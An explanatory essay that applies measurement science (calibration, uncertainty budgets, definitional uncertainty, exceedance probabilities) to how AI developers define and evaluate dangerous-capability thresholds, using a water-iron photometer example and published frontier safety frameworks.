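# Reporting dangerous AI capabilities as a distribution: what measurement science offers for capability thresholds

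## What is read, what is certified, and how uncertainty passes between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. Some of these companies, and some governments, have set levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Evaluators usually use a handful of test scores to judge whether a model has reached such a level. This is a measurement problem. Metrologists, who study measurement, face the same kind of problem when they infer a length, mass or concentration from an instrument's reading and have to decide how far to trust the result. They report a probability distribution over the values the quantity might have, and they account for every known source of error in it.

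Two reference works explain how to get there. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) defines the terms, and the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) gives rules for evaluating and stating uncertainty. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organizations for measurement, standards, science and accreditation, maintains both. Two of its members, ISO and IEC, also publish the texts under their own numbers. In mid-2026 the third edition of the VIM, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), was still in force, while national standards bodies were voting on a draft of the fourth, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026). The core of the GUM is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of a 1995 text. The committee has since added other documents,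 including a general introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), and a volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (July 2026).

### Indication, measured value, measurand

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much iron a town's water supply contains. A chemist fills a vial with the water, adds a reagent that turns red in the presence of iron, and puts the vial into a photometer, an instrument that shines light through a liquid and displays how strongly the liquid absorbs it. The display shows 0.52. That number is the indication, which JCGM's *VIM3 4.1 indication* defines as a "quantity value provided by a measuring instrument or a measuring system". An indication need not be the same kind of quantity as the one being measured. Here the indication is an absorbance, a pure number, but the laboratory wants the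 concentration of iron.

The town wants a concentration in milligrams per liter, so the chemist converts 0.52 into 5.0 milligrams per liter. The result is a measured value, which the JCGM defines as a "quantity value representing a measurement result". Some writers use "measured value" to mean the indication (here 0.52), often enough that the committee added a warning to the entry in 2016.

Neither number is the measurand, which JCGM's *VIM3 2.3 measurand* defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition defined it as the quantity *subject to* measurement. The change matters because the quantity an instrument measures can differ from the intended one. The committee gives two examples. A voltmeter that draws current from a battery may lower the voltage it is measuring. A steel rod in a room at 23 °C has a different length than it would at 20 °C, and the length at 20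 °C is the measurand if the specification gives that temperature. In both cases, a correction is needed to get from the measured quantity to the intended one. For the water supply, the measurand might be the average concentration of dissolved iron over a day, and some of the iron may have stuck to the glass before the chemist measured it. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article on the vocabulary, concludes that analysts have to think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

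These terms apply fairly well to AI testing. If a model solves 52 of 100 hacking exercises, the 52% is an indication. The measurand is some aspect of what the model could do against real networks when used by people with given skills and tools. A measured value would be an estimate of the measurand, in the measurand's own units. To get one, an evaluator needs a way to convert the test score into that estimate, and nobody has established one for most AI tests.

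Under the JCGM's official definitions, a measurement may be a computational process, and the measured property may belong to a "material or virtual object". The draft fourth edition of the VIM, as ISO/IEC circulated it, also keeps the rule that ordinal properties, which one can rank but not meaningfully subtract, count as quantities. This is convenient for AI safety, where danger is often graded in levels. However, measurement in the JCGM's sense requires a comparison with a measurement standard somewhere in the process, and the core text of the GUM mainly concerns well-characterized physical quantities. The committee's thinking about AI is also at an early stage. According to the minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the working group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and one of its main conclusions was that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared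 terminology.

### Calibration, and where the standards come from

Calibration supplies the conversion from indication to measured value. The JCGM defines it as an operation in two steps. In the first, the laboratory takes measurement standards, whose values it already knows to within some stated uncertainty, and records what the instrument shows for each. For the photometer, the chemist would prepare vials with known concentrations of iron, read each one, and fit a line through the points:

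y = a + bx

Here x is the known concentration, y the absorbance, a the intercept (what the instrument shows for water with no iron in it) and b the slope. The second step runs the relation the other way. The chemist now has a reading y from a vial of unknown content and solves for x:

x = (y − a) / b

The fit and the inversion run in opposite directions, and uncertainty enters each differently. During the fit, errors in the standards and scatter in the readings make a and b imprecise. During the inversion, that imprecision passes into x, along with any uncertainty in the new reading. A fitted line on a chart doesn't show this. For instruments whose own uncertainty is large compared with that of the standards, the JCGM describes a calibration diagram, which is a strip rather than a line. Each indication corresponds to a set of possible measured values, and the width of the strip at that indication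 gives the uncertainty that the instrument contributes. Many instruments, and probably most AI tests, also need a curve instead of a straight line, which makes calibration harder.

The Collège Français de Métrologie's *What is a CRM?* explains that a reference material is one homogeneous and stable enough in some property to be used in measurement, such as fish tissue with an established dioxin content. It becomes a certified reference material when an authoritative body issues documentation stating the property's value, with its uncertainty and traceability. JCGM's *VIM3 5.14 certified reference material* gives the example of human serum with a certified cholesterol concentration, which medical laboratories can use to calibrate their analyzers.

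Traceability connects the chemist's 5.0 to everybody else's milligram. JCGM's *VIM3 2.41 metrological traceability* requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" from the result back to an agreed reference, with every link contributing to the total uncertainty. The chemist calibrates against purchased solutions, which the supplier calibrated against a national standard, and the uncertainty grows a little at each step down the chain. The policy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes other organizations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results to its standards, so a laboratory cannot claim traceability just by citing NIST's name. The JCGM notes that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that there are no mistakes.

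AI evaluators have no obvious counterpart to the certified serum. A frozen copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, keeps better than serum, but it has no certified value. To provide one, somebody would have to establish the model's ability to do harm by an independent method more trustworthy than the test being calibrated, and state how uncertain the result was.

### Why the result is a distribution

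The JCGM describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about the true value of the measurand after a measurement. Laboratories most commonly express it as a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. They can also give a coverage interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. The committee ranks a probability distribution for the measurand as the most complete description, because the estimate, the standard uncertainty and any coverage interval can be calculated from it, but it generally cannot be recovered from them. Someone who has the distribution can calculate the probability that the iron exceeds a legal limit, including a limit that nobody had in mind when the chemist did her work. Another laboratory can also use the distribution in a further calculation.

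The water has one average iron concentration on a given day, and the distribution describes what the chemist has reason to believe about it. Under this interpretation, metrologists can treat random flicker in the display and a fixed but unknown fault in the instrument the same way, because both leave the chemist unsure of the value.

Metrologists disagree about the definition of uncertainty. The third edition of the VIM defines it as a parameter that characterizes the dispersion of the values attributed to the measurand, and the wording about "doubt" entered the GUM only with the 2023 introduction. Opponents object that the new wording replaces a mathematical notion with a psychological one, and that it presupposes a single true value, which a loosely specified measurand does not have. In July 2025 the JCGM put the question to a webinar of about 900 people. Of the 450 who responded, two thirds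 favored the new wording, but half also said they needed more justification before forming an opinion, according to the minutes of the JCGM's January 2026 meeting. The draft fourth edition of the VIM keeps the old definition. The choice does not affect the arithmetic, but the objection about loosely specified measurands is relevant to AI, where nearly every measurand is loosely specified.

### Two ways to evaluate an uncertainty, and one that no instrument can reduce

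The GUM describes two ways to evaluate a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation applies statistics to a series of observations. If the chemist reads the vial nine times and the readings average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard uncertainty of the average is 0.03 divided by the square root of nine, or 0.01. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification, earlier experience or expert judgment. Suppose the supplier of a standard solution guarantees its concentration to within 1% and gives no further detail. The chemist can then treat every value in that range as equally probable. The standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of this flat distribution, which is its half-width of 1% divided by the square root of three, or about 0.6%.

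Type A and Type B refer to how an uncertainty is evaluated, whatever kind of error causes it. The uncertainty from a systematic error can be evaluated statistically with the right experiment, and the uncertainty from a random error can be taken from a data sheet. In JCGM's 2008 text, the classification is "for convenience of discussion only", and both types are based on probability distributions and yield standard deviations, so a laboratory can combine them in one sum.

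Type B evaluations matter because repeating a measurement does not reveal errors that stay the same each time. A photometer with a dirty lens gives the same wrong reading every time. Similarly, running an AI model through a test a thousand times gives a very precise pass rate but does not show whether a better prompt would have raised it. The JCGM warns that leaving out a source of uncertainty that contributes meaningfully, or ignoring dependencies between sources without justification, can lead to a wrong decision on whether an item meets its specification.

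A Type B figure based on someone's judgment can look as solid in the final sum as a figure based on a hundred observations. The GUM has no mechanical way to prevent this. The 2023 introduction states that evaluating uncertainty is neither routine nor purely mathematical, and that its quality depends on the understanding, critical analysis and diligence of the people who do it. The method does require the judgment to be stated as a number, which critics can then challenge.

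Definitional uncertainty arises before anyone takes a measurement. The JCGM traces it to the finite amount of detail in the definition of the measurand. For example, a one-meter steel rod lengthens by roughly 12 micrometers for each degree Celsius of warming. If an engineer asks for "the length of the rod" without naming a temperature, and the workshop ranges from 18 to 28 °C, any length within a span of about 120 micrometers fits that description. A better ruler would not narrow the span. Definitional uncertainty is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of a given measurand, and only a change in the definition changes it. Adding "at 20 °C" mostly solves the problem for the rod. For "the ability of an AI model to help with a cyberattack", the definition would have to specify the attacker, the target, and the time and tools available.

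### A worked example

Let the photometer's calibration have given an intercept a of 0.02 and a slope b of 0.10 per milligram per liter. The average reading of the unknown vial is 0.52. Then

x = (0.52 − 0.02) / 0.10 = 5.0 milligrams per liter

The reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.01, the slope 0.002 and the intercept 0.005. These three figures are not comparable as they stand, since a small error in the slope may move x a good deal further than an equal error in the reading. The GUM's law of propagation of uncertainty therefore multiplies each by a sensitivity coefficient, the rate at which x changes when that input changes. In calculus terms this is the partial derivative of x with respect to the input. For the reading and the intercept its size is 1/b, which is 10. For the slope it is x/b, which is 50. Metrologists set the results out in a table that they call an uncertainty budget:

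| Source | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity | Contribution to x (mg/L) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading y | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Slope b | 0.002 | 50 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Intercept a | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Combined | | | 0.15 | 100% |

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squared contributions: √(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = √0.0225 = 0.15. The chemist reports 5.0 milligrams per liter with a standard uncertainty of 0.15.

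If she had looked only at the scatter of her nine readings, she would have reported an uncertainty of 0.10, which is a third too low. Suppose the law permits at most 5.2 milligrams per liter and the distribution is normal. With the same best estimate, the probability that the water exceeds the limit is about 9% if the uncertainty is the full 0.15, but about 2% if it is 0.10.

Taking 900 readings instead of nine would cut the reading's contribution from 0.10 to 0.01, but the combined uncertainty would only fall from 0.15 to 0.11, because the slope and the intercept would be as uncertain as before. To reduce it further, she would have to improve the calibration. An error bar on an AI model's pass rate usually covers the equivalent of the first row of the table, and running the test more often, the easiest remedy for an evaluator, reduces only that part of the uncertainty.

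The assumption that a and b are uncorrelated is doubtful, because the chemist obtained both from the same fit. When all the standards have positive concentrations, a fit that makes the slope too steep usually makes the intercept too low, so the two errors partly cancel. The law of propagation has an extra term for this correlation. With a correlation of −0.8, the combined uncertainty in the example would be 0.12 instead of 0.15, while a positive correlation would raise it above 0.15. Ignoring correlation can therefore make the calculated uncertainty too large or too small, and the error can be large in a budget with many sources that share a common cause.

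The law of propagation also replaces the true relation between inputs and result with a straight-line approximation. This is adequate when the slope is known to 2%. If the chemist knew the slope only to 30%, the distribution of x would have a long tail toward high values, and a symmetric "plus or minus" would misdescribe it. The GUM's alternative is a Monte Carlo calculation, in which a computer draws values of y, a and b at random from their distributions, computes x, and repeats this many thousands of times. The collected values of x approximate the distribution of the measurand. The JCGM treats this procedure as the standard for checking the simpler formula. The formula is still being revised for such cases. The BIPM's page *JCGM Working Group on the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* includes a draft amendment on non-linear models, which the group put into final circulation in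 December 2025.

### What a capability threshold asks for

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. The exact wording varies by developer, but most thresholds concern abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research itself. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer may have to protect its weights more tightly against theft, block certain kinds of request, limit access to vetted customers, or hold back the release until such measures are in place. These steps take time and money, so a false alarm does harm, as a missed danger does. The chemist faces the same kind of problem with the legal limit for iron. In both cases, someone must decide from indications alone which side of the limit the measurand is on.

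The analogy breaks down at the start of the chain, where AI evaluators often leave the measurand unstated. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone show that the measurements are valid. They don't count such evaluations, but they describe how the problem arises. An evaluator reports on a model's "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark, a standardized set of test questions, recorded its accuracy at answering math problems. In the language of the VIM, the evaluator has given an indication the name of a measurand. Keller and colleagues also list open questions. On validity, they ask how to choose a measurement target, how well tests before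 release predict what happens afterwards, how far results depend on the prompt or on test questions that leaked into the training data, and when one AI system may grade another. On interpretation, they ask how to identify, quantify and communicate sources of uncertainty, what human baseline to compare a score with, how to combine results from different tests, and what a report must contain. The remaining questions concern measurement in the field, including whether anyone can reproducibly measure how much an AI model helps people do real laboratory work in biology.

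## Stating what a capability threshold is about

A developer who writes a capability threshold is specifying a measurand, the quantity to be measured. The wording determines which ability counts, who is using it, and what it is compared with. Anything the developer leaves out becomes definitional uncertainty, which more testing cannot reduce.

### What the developers have written down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as the newest in early December. The lower threshold concerns AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, for novel weapons, is more detailed.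 A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy an agent from start to finish, where the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes define several of these terms. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs. "A small number" means, for example, hundreds. The harm is at least on the scale of COVID-19, and "otherwise" refers to a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

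OpenAI tracks three areas in its *Preparedness Framework*: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It grades models as High or, above that, Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, quotes the High thresholds. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats.

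Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, but OpenAI has two thresholds for them, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Critical level, which a model reaches if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

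For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Anthropic's threshold can again be met in two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

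Google DeepMind ties its thresholds more closely to harm. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the biological threshold was defined as help that, in a set of reference scenarios, lets actors with low to medium resources cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber threshold was similar, and one of the AI-research thresholds was based on AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates. Expected harm depends on both what the model can do and how many people would attempt an attack, so two evaluators who agree entirely about a model's capabilities could still disagree about whether it reaches a threshold based on expected harm.

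The table compares four of these thresholds by the details that a metrologist would want.

| Detail | OpenAI, biology (High) | Anthropic, novel weapons | OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | Anthropic, pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Open | Open | Open | Open; concerns a trend across models |
| Safeguards on or off | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Elicitation effort | Open | Open | Open | Open |
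| Tools and budget | Open | Team's funds, roughly | Open | Open |
| Who uses the model | Novices with basic relevant training | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Nobody, beyond setting a goal on one route | Anthropic's own staff, by implication |
| Outcome | Creating a known threat | Designing and deploying an agent, harm at least like COVID-19 | Exploits in many hardened systems, or a novel attack | Two years' progress in one |
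| Baseline | Tools of 2021 | Best AI models of 2023 | None | Expected and fastest extended pace without significant AI help |
| Date | Open | Open | Open | Open; expectations count |

The developers have thought about users, outcomes and baselines, but they have mostly left open the test conditions, which an evaluator can vary most easily. Anthropic does settle the date and the models elsewhere in its policy, where it says that each periodic Risk Report covers specified models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It explains the remaining vagueness by saying it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This is a fair reason not to name the tests but a weaker one for not specifying the measurand, since a town can define the iron limit for its water without choosing the photometer that will measure it.

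A single word can change which models meet a threshold. OpenAI's High cyber level refers to "existing" bottlenecks but gives no date for them. As attackers adopt AI tools, some of those bottlenecks disappear, so a later model with the same ability removes fewer of them. Paraphrasing a threshold can also change which models meet it. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that the model Astra had reached the Critical level, describes the threshold as an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The August statement has no condition about tools and access. A model that needs a human nudge twice a day would fail a test of working "without human intervention", but could pass under the paraphrase.

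Developers also change the wording of their thresholds. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in the same month that OpenAI was revising its framework. Developers have good reason to revise a poor definition, but verdicts under the old and new wordings are then about different measurands, so a reader cannot treat them as points on one trend.

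### One threshold, two answers

Anthropic's doubled pace is the most quantitative of these thresholds, so it is a good place to see how much the definition leaves undecided. By "double the rate of progress", Anthropic means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Its own example starts with a year in which computing power triples and the efficiency of algorithms triples, for a ninefold gain in "effective" scale. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled pace is an 81-fold gain in one year. The pace is therefore logarithmic:

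pace ratio = log(gain this year) / log(gain in a baseline year) = log 81 / log 9 = 2

If AI doubled only the pace of algorithmic improvement, algorithms would improve 9-fold while computing power still tripled. The total gain would be 27-fold and the ratio would be log 27 / log 9 = 1.5, short of the threshold of 2. To reach the threshold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their baseline pace. This is one reason Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

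Now take two careful readers of this threshold.

The first reader looks back, reasoning that the measurand must be something existing systems have done because the threshold is about "AI systems that can" automate or dramatically accelerate research. This reader compares the pace of the past year with the fastest extended pace that Anthropic achieved without much help from AI. A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that its speedup in 2025 came from factors other than AI. This reader therefore includes 2025 in the baseline, provided the year spans enough generations.

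The second reader treats a forecast about models still in training as enough, because Anthropic counts a doubling that it will "observe or expect". This reader also sets the baseline before 2025, reasoning that AI was already contributing by then, even if it was not the main cause.

Suppose progress on some agreed index ran at 8 points a year before 2025, 11 points in 2025 and 20 points in the past year. The first reader divides 20 by 11, gets about 1.8, and concludes that Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. The second reader uses the earlier baseline, divides 20 by 8, gets 2.5, and concludes that it has, without needing the forecast. Both readers used the same figures, and the figures were exact, so a better index would not resolve their disagreement.

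The disagreement is plausible. Zinner reports that on November 9, 2026, Anthropic published a document stating that its newest model did not meet the threshold, and that the next day it told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a model and the second is about the company's trajectory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had by then examined Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a colleague of the reviewers, read the policy alongside METR's findings and reached a firmer conclusion about the autumn, that Anthropic appeared to be past the threshold.

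Ordinary measurement uncertainty is large here as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate of the speedup as roughly 2, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. Better data could narrow that interval but wouldn't settle which baseline to use. With an estimate this close to 2, the choice of baseline could easily determine whether the threshold is met.

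### The same threshold, fully specified

A metrologist would write down the measurand before looking at any data. The definition below covers the backward-looking case. Its dates and cutoffs are examples, and Anthropic could defend others.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Quantity | R, the pace of progress during the window divided by the baseline pace |
| Object | The most capable model in use inside Anthropic at each end of the window, released or not |
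| Window | December 1, 2025 to December 1, 2026; no forecasts |
| Unit of progress | Logarithm of effective compute: the computing power that a frozen 2023 training method would need to match the model on a fixed, unpublished set of tasks |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Elicitation | The best result that five experienced engineers can obtain in four weeks, with the same effort for both models |
| Tools and budget | One named set of agent software; spending per task up to the cost of a skilled person doing it |
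| Users | The model works alone on the tasks; Anthropic's research staff use it in their normal work during the window |
| Baseline | The highest average pace over at least three consecutive model generations completed before January 1, 2025 |
| Share due to AI | The fraction of the excess pace that would vanish if staff had kept only the AI models of January 1, 2025, with headcount and computing power unchanged |
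| Outcome for the threshold | R of at least 2, and a share due to AI of at least one half |

Anthropic's forward-looking clause needs a separate specification, with R defined over the coming year, and would have its own, wider distribution. If the two distributions were reported separately, readers wouldn't have to guess whether "met" refers to something that has happened.

The measurement is still hard after the table is filled in. Nobody can rerun a year at Anthropic with the old models, so the share due to AI is a counterfactual that researchers can estimate only from surveys, small experiments and models of the research process. The uncertainty may be enormous, but it is now about a stated number, so an evaluator can enter it in an uncertainty budget where others can dispute its size. Some definitional uncertainty also remains, because five other engineers would get somewhat different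 results. The specification only has to make this definitional uncertainty small compared with the other uncertainties.

Each detail added to the definition makes the measurand easier to identify, but also ties it more closely to one set of tasks, one software setup and one year. A company could then measure R very accurately and still learn little about whether AI research is moving beyond human control, which is the reason for measuring R.

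### Two steps away from what matters

Gregory Lewis describes this problem in an essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Drawing a conclusion from a test takes two steps, which Lewis calls hops. The first goes from the measurement to the measurand, and the second from the measurand to the thing one actually cares about. On a school math test, a score of 6 out of 10 stands for some ability to answer such questions, which in turn stands for being good at math. The first step depends on the test's reliability, and the second on its construct validity, meaning how well the tested ability represents the broader one.

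Metrologists have worked hard on the first step, which includes calibration and uncertainty budgets. For the second, they mainly advise choosing the measurand well, and in physical measurement that is often enough. To find out how fast a person runs, one can time them over 100 meters and be nearly done. Lewis contrasts this with football. Running speed has an excellent scale, and a faster player is better, other things being equal, but footballing ability is not proportional to speed.

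No measurand is both easy to infer from test scores and closely tied to what people care about, but an AI developer can choose which of these difficulties is greater. Google DeepMind's expected harm is close to what people care about but very hard to infer from any test score. A threshold defined as solving half of a given set of hacking exercises would be easy to test but hard to relate to harm. OpenAI's biological threshold falls between these two, and testing it directly would require an experiment comparing how novices perform with and without the model.

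Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat a capability as a disposition, a stable property that shows only under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though it is not breaking, because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough. Engineers measure its fragility by finding how hard a blow is needed to break it. Similarly, a model's capability is a fact about what the model would do on tasks of varying difficulty, and a test result is one manifestation of it.

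On this account, every disposition meets three conditions. It has a causal basis: properties of the system and of its situation jointly produce the behavior. It comes in degrees. And one can compare two systems by it, even if nobody has tested them in identical situations. Voudouris and colleagues write the object of measurement as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behavior, such as a successful attack, π stands for the features of the situation that influence it, and θ for the hidden properties of the system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how the probability changes. For cyberattacks, π might include how many flaws an attacker has to combine and how novel they are.

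Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attacks that need one flaw and 10% of those that need six. It would score 74% on a benchmark with 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, but 26% if the proportions were reversed. Because the score depends on the mix of tasks, the two success rates describe the model better than either score alone, and a full curve of success against difficulty would be better still. A developer could then state the threshold as a point on the curve, such as a 50% chance of success on attacks that combine four flaws, which would put a number on "many hardened systems".

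The same framework helps with the missing line about safeguards. Voudouris and colleagues separate capabilities, which vary with the demands of a task, from propensities, which vary with incentives, such as whether the user seems malicious. A refusal to help build a weapon is evidence of a propensity. The model may still have the ability, and someone who steals the weights or finds the right prompt may be able to use it. Capability thresholds are used to decide which safeguards a model needs, so testing with the safeguards on would be circular. The evaluator should look for the highest success rate that a determined user could obtain within a stated budget, which is also why the specification above has a line for elicitation.

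Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their proposal, which is that nobody has a mature theory of which features make a task hard for a language model. Without one, an evaluator can vary the number of flaws and still miss what limits the model. This gap matters most where direct tests are too dangerous. For those cases, the researchers suggest measuring performance on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. But they concede that finding features shared by the harmless and harmful tasks is the main scientific challenge.

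*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. Most of the benchmark papers defined the concept they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. A paper can define "reasoning" clearly and readers may still mean something else by it, so a benchmark's definition may not match a threshold's even when both use the same word.

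### Whether a threshold needs a scale

Lewis raises the more radical objection that capability may have no interval scale, meaning a scale on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, but benchmark percentages do not when used to measure ability, because going from 50% to 60% may take a small advance in ability and going from 90% to 100% a very large one, or the reverse. If capability has no interval scale, saying that a model is "10 points below the threshold" may be meaningless.

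A threshold, though, needs only order. The question is whether the model is above the line, and one can answer it without knowing how far above. The probability of exceeding a threshold has the same robustness. If X is the uncertain capability, t the threshold, and f any transformation that preserves order, then

P(X > t) = P(f(X) > f(t))

Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change this exceedance probability. Lewis agrees that the two steps mostly preserve order, so a model with a higher score is probably better at the underlying skill. The percentiles of the distribution also carry over to the new scale, but the mean, the standard uncertainty and any margin expressed in points do not. For a report on a capability threshold, this favors the exceedance probability over a "plus or minus".

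An evaluator still has to locate t on the test's scale and cannot do so from an ordering of models alone. Mineralogists solved the corresponding problem for hardness with reference minerals. They can tell that a sample is harder than quartz if it scratches quartz, without needing a unit of hardness. The AI counterpart would be a model or a group of people independently known to be at the threshold. Anyone who uses the GUM's law of propagation to obtain the distribution also assumes an interval scale for the inputs, because the law works with differences and slopes.

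Some thresholds need more than a ranking of models. Anthropic's doubled-pace threshold compares two differences in capability, so whether it is met depends on the scale. If a capability index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next, the yearly gain doubles from 10 to 20. But if true capability is proportional to the logarithm of the index, the second gain is only 1.75 times the first, and if it is proportional to the square of the index, the second gain is 2.29 times the first. All three scales rank the models in the same order, but the gain at least doubles on only two of them.

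This bears on the evidence, because the public measure in METR's assessment, as Cotra explains, is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, builds that index by assuming that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% lies 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% lies 1 unit below, so they are 3 units apart. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but give different distances. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall trend. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to tell current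 models apart, so the benchmarks change as the models do. If newer benchmarks cover narrower ranges of ability, steady progress on the index could hide a slowdown.

Anthropic could avoid the index by defining progress in effective compute, which has a natural unit, as its own example and the specification above both do. But the measurand would then be an amount of computing, and inferring capability from it would again require Lewis's second step. Early warning runs into the same difficulty. A developer who announces that its models are "approaching" a threshold, and wants to know whether safeguards will be ready in time, has to extrapolate, which requires more than an ordinal scale.

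Metrologists might also object to the threshold because "crossed" and "not crossed" are categories. The third edition of the VIM excludes nominal properties, such as the color of a paint sample, from measurement because they have no magnitude. Some specialists call finding out which category an object belongs to "examination". Bilson and colleagues (2025), in *A Metrological Framework for Uncertainty Evaluation in Machine Learning Classification Models*, point out that the VIM does not define uncertainty for nominal properties and the GUM does not address it, although every AI system that sorts images or makes diagnoses outputs such a property. They propose describing this uncertainty with a probability for each category and extending the GUM to cover it.

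Reports on capability thresholds can easily avoid this dispute. "Not crossed" and "crossed" have an order, unlike red and blue, so they are closer to ordinal properties, which the VIM counts as quantities. A simpler solution is to make the measurand R, or the success rate on attacks that combine four flaws, instead of the category. "Crossed" is then a conclusion that someone draws from the measurand's distribution, as with the legal limit for iron.

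## How far a test score can be off

A test score can be inaccurate even when the measurand is clear. Some errors are random, so another run or another set of questions would have given a different score. Other errors shift the score in the same direction every time, as the dirty lens did with the photometer's readings.

### Two measurands behind one percentage

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. For a benchmark of 50 hacking exercises, benchmark accuracy covers those 50, while generalized accuracy covers every exercise that the benchmark's writers could equally well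 have written.

The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often the same percentage, but their uncertainties differ. Most evaluators divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting error bar is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from sampling the questions, and a benchmark's questions are fixed. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, model A may beat model B on the benchmark's questions without enough evidence that it is better at the subject as a whole.

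A capability threshold nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, since real attackers will target networks other than the 50 practice ones. But the wider population of exercises is an assumption, because nobody drew the test exercises at random from a list of all possible ones. If the test developers preferred exercises that were easy to grade, the statistics will apply to a population of easily graded exercises.

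To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard tool in other sciences that AI evaluators rarely use. In its simplest form it looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d

Here p is the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, and d is the question's difficulty. The curve is the same S-shaped one behind Epoch AI's index, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. The method is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed number to estimate, but the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. After fitting the abilities and difficulties together, the evaluator can average p over the distribution of difficulties, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark has.

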